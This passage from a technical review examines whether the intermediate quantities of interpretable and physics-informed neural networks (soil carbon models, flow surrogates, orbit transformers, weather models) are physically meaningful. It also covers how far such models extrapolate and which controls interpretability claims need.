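| 5 °C | 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 / 2 = 1.33 |
| 15 °C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 °C | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 |

Every prediction is exactly right, but an ecologist reading the model would conclude that the base rate, R_b, falls as the air warms, when it is constant. No amount of respiration data could correct this as long as the encoder can make R_b depend on temperature.

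The penalty on the number of inputs is meant to prevent such compensation. In Fan and colleagues' test data, the true R_b depended on sunlight and its rate of change but not on temperature, although temperature and sunlight are strongly correlated. ScIReN recovered R_b almost perfectly. In a harder version of the test, removing the penalty lowered the R² for R_b from 0.999 to 0.875 but barely changed the accuracy of the predicted respiration. However, the penalty relies on the assumption that few inputs matter. If two correlated inputs both affected R_b in nature, the penalty could remove one of them.

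The second example is the carbon stored in soil. The process model, part of a widely used land model called CLM5, divides the soil into 20 layers with seven types of carbon each. For each of the 140 pools, the carbon flowing in has to equal the carbon flowing out. Fan and colleagues generated artificial measurements from this model with four known parameters that varied with local conditions, then tried to recover the parameters:

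| Model | R² for soil carbon | R² for the hidden parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0.933 | – |
| Neural network + process model, S-shaped limits | 0.996 | 0.226 |
| Neural network + process model, straight limits | 0.995 | 0.721 |
| ScIReN | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The model in the second row makes nearly perfect predictions, and every step after its encoder is textbook soil science, yet its parameters are mostly wrong and varied enormously between runs. Good predictions from a model with physical steps therefore don't show that the values passed between those steps are physically meaningful.

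ScIReN's success here is limited evidence that it works in general, because Fan and colleagues generated the true parameters by adding up curves of a few inputs each, which is exactly the form ScIReN assumes. Nobody knows the true parameters for real soils. The curves learned from real measurements agree with established ecology, for example that carbon moves faster through warmer soil, but Fan and colleagues made that comparison after seeing the curves.

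### A flow field as a sum of local parts

Fluid simulations rarely reduce to a handful of parameters, because the output is a whole field of velocities or pressures. Kumar, Bjorgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Courant*, divide the output instead. Their surrogate, also called Courant, chooses 64 or 256 anchor points in the flow and gives each a list of 128 numbers:

flow data → numbers at the anchors → (for changing flows) step forward in time → weighted sum → field

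At any position x, the decoder calculates weights that add up to 1 and uses them to combine what the anchors contribute. The prediction is therefore an exact sum:

u(x) = u₀ + δ₁(x) + δ₂(x) + … + δ_L(x)

In a simplified case, three anchors supply velocities of 2, 5 and 1. At a position where their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they contribute 1.4, 1.0 and 0.1, which add up to a predicted velocity of 2.5. The second anchor's weight would normally be larger at a position closer to it. Training uses only the error in the predicted field, with no term for making contributions local.

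For flow past a cylinder, the contributions were nevertheless fairly compact. Of three anchors that Kumar and colleagues examined, one followed the vortices just behind the cylinder, another the vortices further downstream, and the third the thin layer of fluid at the cylinder's surface. An engineer who finds an error in the far wake can at least see which anchors produced it. The contributions were more spread out in a branching pipe and a centrifugal pump, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they judged all of this by eye. The contributions also overlap everywhere to some degree, because the weights are never exactly zero.

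Any network whose last layer is a weighted sum divides its output exactly into one part per neuron, so the exactness of Courant's sum is not an achievement in itself. Courant's advantage is that each part has a location. But a location is not a physical process, and the anchors exchange information before the decoder uses them, so the contribution of an anchor in the wake can depend on the entire flow. An engineer can see where each part of the answer belongs, but learns much less about how the network calculated it.

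### When the built-in law is wrong

The library in Champion and colleagues' design has to contain the right terms before training starts. Without the sine, a model trained on swings of up to 75 degrees would probably find something close to

z̈ = −(z − z³/6)

which is a good approximation at first. At 75 degrees, the expression in brackets is 0.935, and the true sine is 0.966. At 150 degrees, it is −0.37 where the sine is 0.5, so the equation would push the pendulum up towards the top instead of down. Nothing in the training data would reveal the problem.

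Even when the right term is in the library, training can choose the wrong one. With the older method, seven of Gao and Kutz's ten runs on the real rod returned z̈ = −7.10z, with z in place of the correct sin z, and the other three found no law. The two terms are nearly equal for small swings, but this rod started at 75 degrees, where z is 35% larger than sin z.

Such a mistake is easier to notice when the rest of the model is rigid, because the predictions get worse, whereas a flexible model can predict well even when its parameters are wrong. Fan and colleagues tested a version of the respiration problem in which the base rate follows a V-shaped function of two inputs combined. ScIReN with one layer of curves can't represent this function, and its R² for respiration was only 0.651, against 0.961 with two layers. A score that low would show a user that something was missing. An ordinary neural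 network combined with the respiration equation, with a smooth curve keeping the base rate positive, scored 0.948 on the same problem, close to the best models, but its R² for the base rate was −0.265, worse than always guessing the average.

### The price in accuracy

The results of comparisons with less constrained models are mixed. In the table, "error" is the average absolute error relative to the size of the field. The less constrained model for the flows is Transolver, a transformer-based surrogate.

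| Task | Measure | Less constrained | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell stage | Accuracy | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| Respiration, simulated | R² | 0.968 | 0.976 |
| Soil carbon, simulated | R² | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Soil carbon, measured | R² | 0.552 | 0.582 |
| Flow past a cylinder | Error | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Centrifugal pump | Error | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow around an aerofoil | Error | 0.0019 | 0.014 |

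The two simulated carbon tasks favour the interpretable model because the equations inside it also generated the data. They still show that correct equations can help. When Fan and colleagues left the hottest fifth of the respiration data out of training, the models with built-in equations predicted it better than the plain network did.

Measured soil carbon is a fairer test, and on it ScIReN and the plain network perform about equally well. The gap in R² between them was 0.03, while the plain network's R² varied by 0.17 between different divisions of the data. The plain network's average absolute error was slightly lower than ScIReN's. This supports a modest form of Rudin's position, since an ecologist loses no measurable accuracy by choosing the readable model. But with only 1,018 locations, a flexible network was unlikely to show an advantage.

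Courant is a weaker test of the argument because it contains no physical law and its errors have several possible causes. Kumar and colleagues also trained a version whose hidden lists were not tied to positions in space. That version's error was slightly lower for the pipe and the pump and slightly higher for the cylinder, so the anchors seem to add little error. Courant's size may also contribute, since it has only about a third as many parameters as Transolver. Its sevenfold larger error on the aerofoil is harder to dismiss, and they attribute the gap on small, regular grids to an encoder built for irregular ones.

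Accuracy is also an unreliable guide to the right equation. Champion and colleagues trained ten models on data from the Lorenz system, whose equations have seven terms. Two of the models had seven terms and could be rewritten in the correct form, but two others had ten terms and smaller errors on test data. Champion and colleagues correctly preferred the shorter equations, but choosing by error alone would have given them the wrong ones.

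The case for expressive models is strongest when nobody knows the right quantities. The networks trained on atomic nuclei, for example, contained a staircase pattern resembling a correction from the nuclear shell model, although nothing in their design referred to shells. The dense cell classifier also learned a link between a cell's stage and the space around it, which its designers had not asked for. Soelistyo and Lowe treat this as an error because their question was about the central cell alone. For a biologist studying how crowding affects cell division, the link might be the most interesting result in the paper, and the four-variable formula could not have revealed it.

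Scientists can also use the two approaches to check each other. If a free network clearly outperforms a model built from physical steps on the same measurements, the steps may be missing something, and scientists can look for it in the cases where the two models disagree. Equal accuracy is less informative, because the physical model's parameters may be compensating for a missing process. To rule that out, scientists need some direct measurements of the hidden quantities, such as readings from a snow gauge on the mountain or a decay rate measured in the laboratory.

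## Whether the steps are the model's own and how far they hold

Snow gauge readings can confirm that a hidden quantity in the river network matches the snow on the mountain, but that quantity may still belong to only one of several ways of dividing the same calculation into steps.

### Two accounts of the same sum

Suppose the network predicts a day's flow of 4 by adding two hidden quantities, a = 3 and b = 1. One hydrologist reads a as meltwater and b as rain. Another works with the sum p = a + b = 4 and the difference q = a − b = 2. In the second account, the last step returns p, and q has no effect on the flow. Both accounts are exact, and a hydrologist can convert one into the other, since a = (p + q)/2 and b = (p − q)/2.

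Any hidden layer allows this. If h is the list of activations and the rest of the network computes g(h), a researcher can pick any invertible function φ and write

z = φ(h)

output = g(φ⁻¹(z))

The new quantities z carry the same information as h and lead to the same output for every input.

Interventions alone don't settle the choice between the two accounts. Setting b to 0 lowers the flow to 3, as the first account predicts. Setting q to 0 while holding p fixed makes a and b both 2 and leaves the flow at 4, as the second account predicts. Such experiments would rule out a wrong account, such as one in which the flow is always a + 1, but here both accounts are right.

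Researchers therefore add requirements such as sparsity, which favours accounts with few active quantities at a time. If snowmelt and rain occur on different days, typical values of meltwater and rain, (a, b), are (3, 0) and (0, 1), with one quantity active. The corresponding sums and differences are (3, 3) and (1, −1), with two active, so sparsity selects meltwater and rain. But if melt and rain always came in equal amounts, the difference q would always be zero and sparsity would select the sum and difference. Which pair sparsity selects depends on the weather in the sample as well as on the network.

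Changing an input whose physical effect is known can also help. A warmer day should produce more meltwater but no more rain, so only a changes in the first account, while both p and q change in the second. Simplicity is harder to apply because the second account has a simpler last step, but an earlier step now has to calculate melt and rain together. A fair comparison has to include every step.

The choice of φ matters even more when φ can be any function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some φ makes the two match, even when the match is tested with interventions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A flexible enough φ can then identify the input from its activations and carry out the algorithm itself, much as a nonlinear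 probe can memorise the average soil moisture of each river basin.

They also showed this on language models with random parameters. The task was to work out who receives something in a sentence, and the test copied intermediate quantities between runs. With a flexible φ, the untrained models responded as the algorithm would 100% of the time. Restricting φ to linear functions avoids this problem, but the sum and difference above are also linear, so more than one account remains possible. The restriction also assumes that the network stores its quantities linearly, which may be false. As training progressed, a simpler φ was enough, so researchers could measure how complicated φ has to be before and after training.

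### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate it:

| x, y | x or y | x and y | x but not y | y but not x | XOR |
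|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One method takes the cases where "x or y" holds and removes those where "x and y" holds. Another combines the cases where "x but not y" holds with those where "y but not x" holds. The two methods use different intermediate quantities but always give the same answer.

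The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 consistent ways of assigning logical operations to its neurons, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be implemented. Both algorithms fitted, in a total of 159 ways, and all of them passed every intervention test.

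When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for scientific models. Apart from some added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so even a complete set of interventions covers few distinct cases. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A weather model has to predict hundreds of variables from continuous inputs, which should rule out many more explanations. Still, the result means that a perfect score on a set of tests doesn't prove that an explanation is the only one, so anyone who proposes a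 circuit should also look for a second one that scores as well.

### Features that depend on the random start

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own coordinates for the activations, so one check is to retrain it and see whether it learns the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, so only the random starting values differed.

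An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner whether the algorithm compared encoder or decoder directions, and if both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance would usually produce, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle.

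The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shared only 42% of their features, and the share fell to 30% for a larger SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs matched more features, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Unshared features tended to be harder to describe, but some had very clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A good description therefore doesn't show that a feature is a natural unit of the model. In a weather model, one dictionary might have a single feature for cyclones while another has separate features for Atlantic and Pacific cyclones, and both might reconstruct the activations equally well.

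The percentages don't apply directly to GraphCast, whose main SAE had only 4,096 features. In Pythia, dictionaries agreed more when they were smaller or trained for longer. SAEs with a penalty on total activity also agreed more than those with the TopK rule, which the GraphCast studies used. But a repeatable method isn't necessarily faithful. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time, even if the network uses none of them as separate quantities.

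### Accurate orbits without Newton's force

Training can also produce a network that predicts a physical system very well without the quantities a physicist would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict which bins each planet's next position would fall in.

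The transformer predicted new orbits very well. Its R² was above 0.9999, though repeating the last position would already give about 0.998, because planets move little between observations. The transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of this simple forecast one step ahead, and roughly 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics by briefly retraining it on new tasks and studying how it generalised from a few examples. A network that already uses masses, relative positions and velocities should easily learn another quantity calculated from them. But in 100 small tasks of this kind, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

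They then trained it to predict gravitational force. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions at the remaining points were poor. In a larger test with about 10,000 systems, they used PySR to search for a formula that reproduced the predicted strength of the force:

| Source of the predictions | Formula found |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
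| Transformer, one sample | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Transformer, another sample | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Simple model given the true state, all five samples | m₁m₂/r² |

PySR returned a different formula for each of five samples of the transformer's predictions. The safer conclusion is that the predictions do not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues go further and conclude that the transformer behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. The evidence does not establish this, because all five samples were drawn at random from the same test set and PySR returns a formula even when no short formula fits.

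The comparison with the simple model was also somewhat unfair. A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the transformer couldn't infer that mass from positions, while the simple model received it. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two known forces from every test system in the training data. For the test on our solar system, they also rescaled each planet's forces to remove the effect of its mass. A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better, and the search returned m₁/exp(r). Missing masses therefore probably don't explain the whole failure.

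However, the test is indirect. Retraining shows what the transformer can easily learn to output, but the transformer might have originally calculated orbits using a force in a form that retraining did not reveal.

### Why the force was missing

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the bins. The transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so at first bin 3,500 is no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The model has to learn which bins are neighbours during training. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit formed four blurred clusters. Newton's force depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such imprecise coordinates.

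In a simpler experiment with sine waves, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training observations. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates, but small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely solved this, but the network still fitted ellipses unless it received only two past positions as input.

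That last remedy depends on the simplification that every star in their simulations has the same mass, so a planet's position alone determines its acceleration. Vafa and colleagues had varied the star's mass by a factor of ten, and a network needs at least three positions to infer that mass. The original transformer could not have done its task accurately if it had been restricted to two positions.

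The two studies are otherwise consistent. The coordinate format and input length affected which quantities the networks encoded, although neither has anything to do with gravity. A decomposition of one orbit model may therefore be wrong for another that is just as accurate.

### A law inside and outside the training range

For the orbits used in training, fitting an ellipse and calculating the Newtonian force both give the right answer. They would disagree if something pushed a planet halfway through. The force calculation would continue from the new velocity, while an ellipse fitted to all past positions would mix two different orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that use forces would handle unfamiliar cases like this better.

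Even a network that encodes the right quantity may do so only within the range of its training data. The training orbits stay between 0.1 and 3.6 units from the star. A network could represent the force accurately throughout this range and get it badly wrong at 10 units, where Newton's law still holds. The range over which a network follows a law therefore has to be measured. *LAWFUL* gives the range of speeds over which the radar network followed the Doppler law.

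### Cyclones stronger than any in training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, measured this kind of limit in the weather model FourCastNet. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They removed strong cyclones from the training data so that such storms would be gray swans for the model, then tested it on 20 real storms of the highest category, which in their data meant a central pressure below 970 hPa.

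| Samples removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| All with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (25%) | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Those with strong cyclones in one ocean basin | Much better than the row above, usually worse than with all data |

They trained 25 networks, five from different random starts for each training set, with separate sets for the western Pacific and the North Atlantic. The control, which removed data at random, showed that the smaller amount of data didn't cause the failure.

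For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all 255 forecasts from the networks trained on all the data reached Category 5 pressure, while every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa. When the latter networks started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken. Yet they were about as accurate as the others for global weather, cyclone tracks and weaker storms, so ordinary scores did not reveal this failure.

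The networks' training data included pressures below 988 hPa from storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help because those storms get their energy in a different way and their winds are less closely related to their central pressure. Tropical cyclones in another ocean were more useful because they work in the same way. The networks seem to have learned something about tropical cyclones that applies in more than one place but not at every strength.

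Sun and colleagues also checked gradient wind balance, the relation between wind and pressure slope that the altered storms in GraphCast had closely satisfied. FourCastNet violated it within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, whether or not its training data included strong cyclones. Even the networks that forecast severe storms fairly well violated the balance, so the violation can't explain why the others failed.

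FourCastNet is an older model, and cyclone forecasts have improved a lot since. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that WeatherNext Cyclones gained a day or more of lead time over leading operational models for storms from 2023 to 2025. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 cyclones and found that two operational AI models outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. Neither result comes from a model trained with strong storms removed from its data, so they don't show whether a model can extrapolate to storms stronger than those it trained on. For record-breaking weather, physics-based models do better than AI models, according to the title of *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

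### Record rain in Dubai

In April 2024, Dubai had about 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 kilometres wide. GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, although the highest value there in their training data was 33 millimetres. This looks like successful extrapolation.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that the models could instead have learned from similar storms, which had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. To test this, they briefly retrained GraphCast on data in which similar storms outside Dubai never produced more than 30 millimetres of rain. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly.

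The experiment is good evidence that GraphCast uses a shared rule for rain in different regions. It is weaker evidence against extrapolation, because it capped the rain from heavy storms instead of removing the storms. GraphCast learned from the altered data that even very moist storms produce at most 30 millimetres of rain, and a shared rule would apply that false limit to Dubai. Training from scratch without the heavy storms would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues considered it too expensive.

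GraphCast also underpredicts heavy rain that lies within its training range, so staying within that range doesn't guarantee that a step works. For five storms with 90 to 100 millimetres of rain, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60, although its training data included amounts as high as 126. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to smoothing, since networks learn large-scale patterns more easily than small ones.

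### Controls for a proposed decomposition

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this story to argue that researchers should run their methods on networks that can't contain the mechanism they are looking for. For the river network, four controls would test the claim that it stores snow:

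| Control | Test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Repeat the analysis with random parameters | The "snow" is just as easy to find |
| Repeated runs | Train new SAEs on the same network | The snow feature has no counterpart |
| Rival explanations | Try total winter precipitation and the date instead | A rival predicts the network's responses as well or better |
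| Unseen conditions | Examine winters warmer than any used to develop the account | The account no longer predicts the network's output |

The first control is necessary even when features have convincing descriptions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs often got similar scores on trained and untrained language models when a program judged how interpretable their features were. Comparing features with outside labels can be a stricter test, as Simon and Zou showed by shuffling ESM-2's parameters.

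Researchers can also randomise a single block of the network, to test whether a result depends on that block, or use a partly trained version. The null networks in *PHYSSAE* included some trained on other equations, which is a stricter test than using only untrained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes testing the dictionary itself by fixing its directions at random values and training only the remaining parts. If the results are as good as those from a fully trained dictionary, learning the directions contributed little.

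If new SAEs trained on the same river network keep finding a snow feature, the finding probably doesn't depend on one SAE's random start. If newly trained river networks also represent snow, then representing it is a common solution to the forecasting problem. Even if they don't, the snow explanation may still be faithful to the original network. Training new SAEs could also help show whether the unstable feature patterns in the Walrus study came from the model or the SAE.

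When the data can't separate several explanations of a network's output, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting which explanations are allowed, for example by limiting their complexity. When the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the output alone, the paper recommends more targeted interventions. In the river network, that could mean removing a snow store and a running total of winter precipitation, separately and together.

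Under unseen conditions, the account may stop describing the network, or the network may stop describing nature, and these failures are easy to confuse. A faithful account of the FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones would have to include their stall near 980 hPa, even though real cyclones have no such limit.
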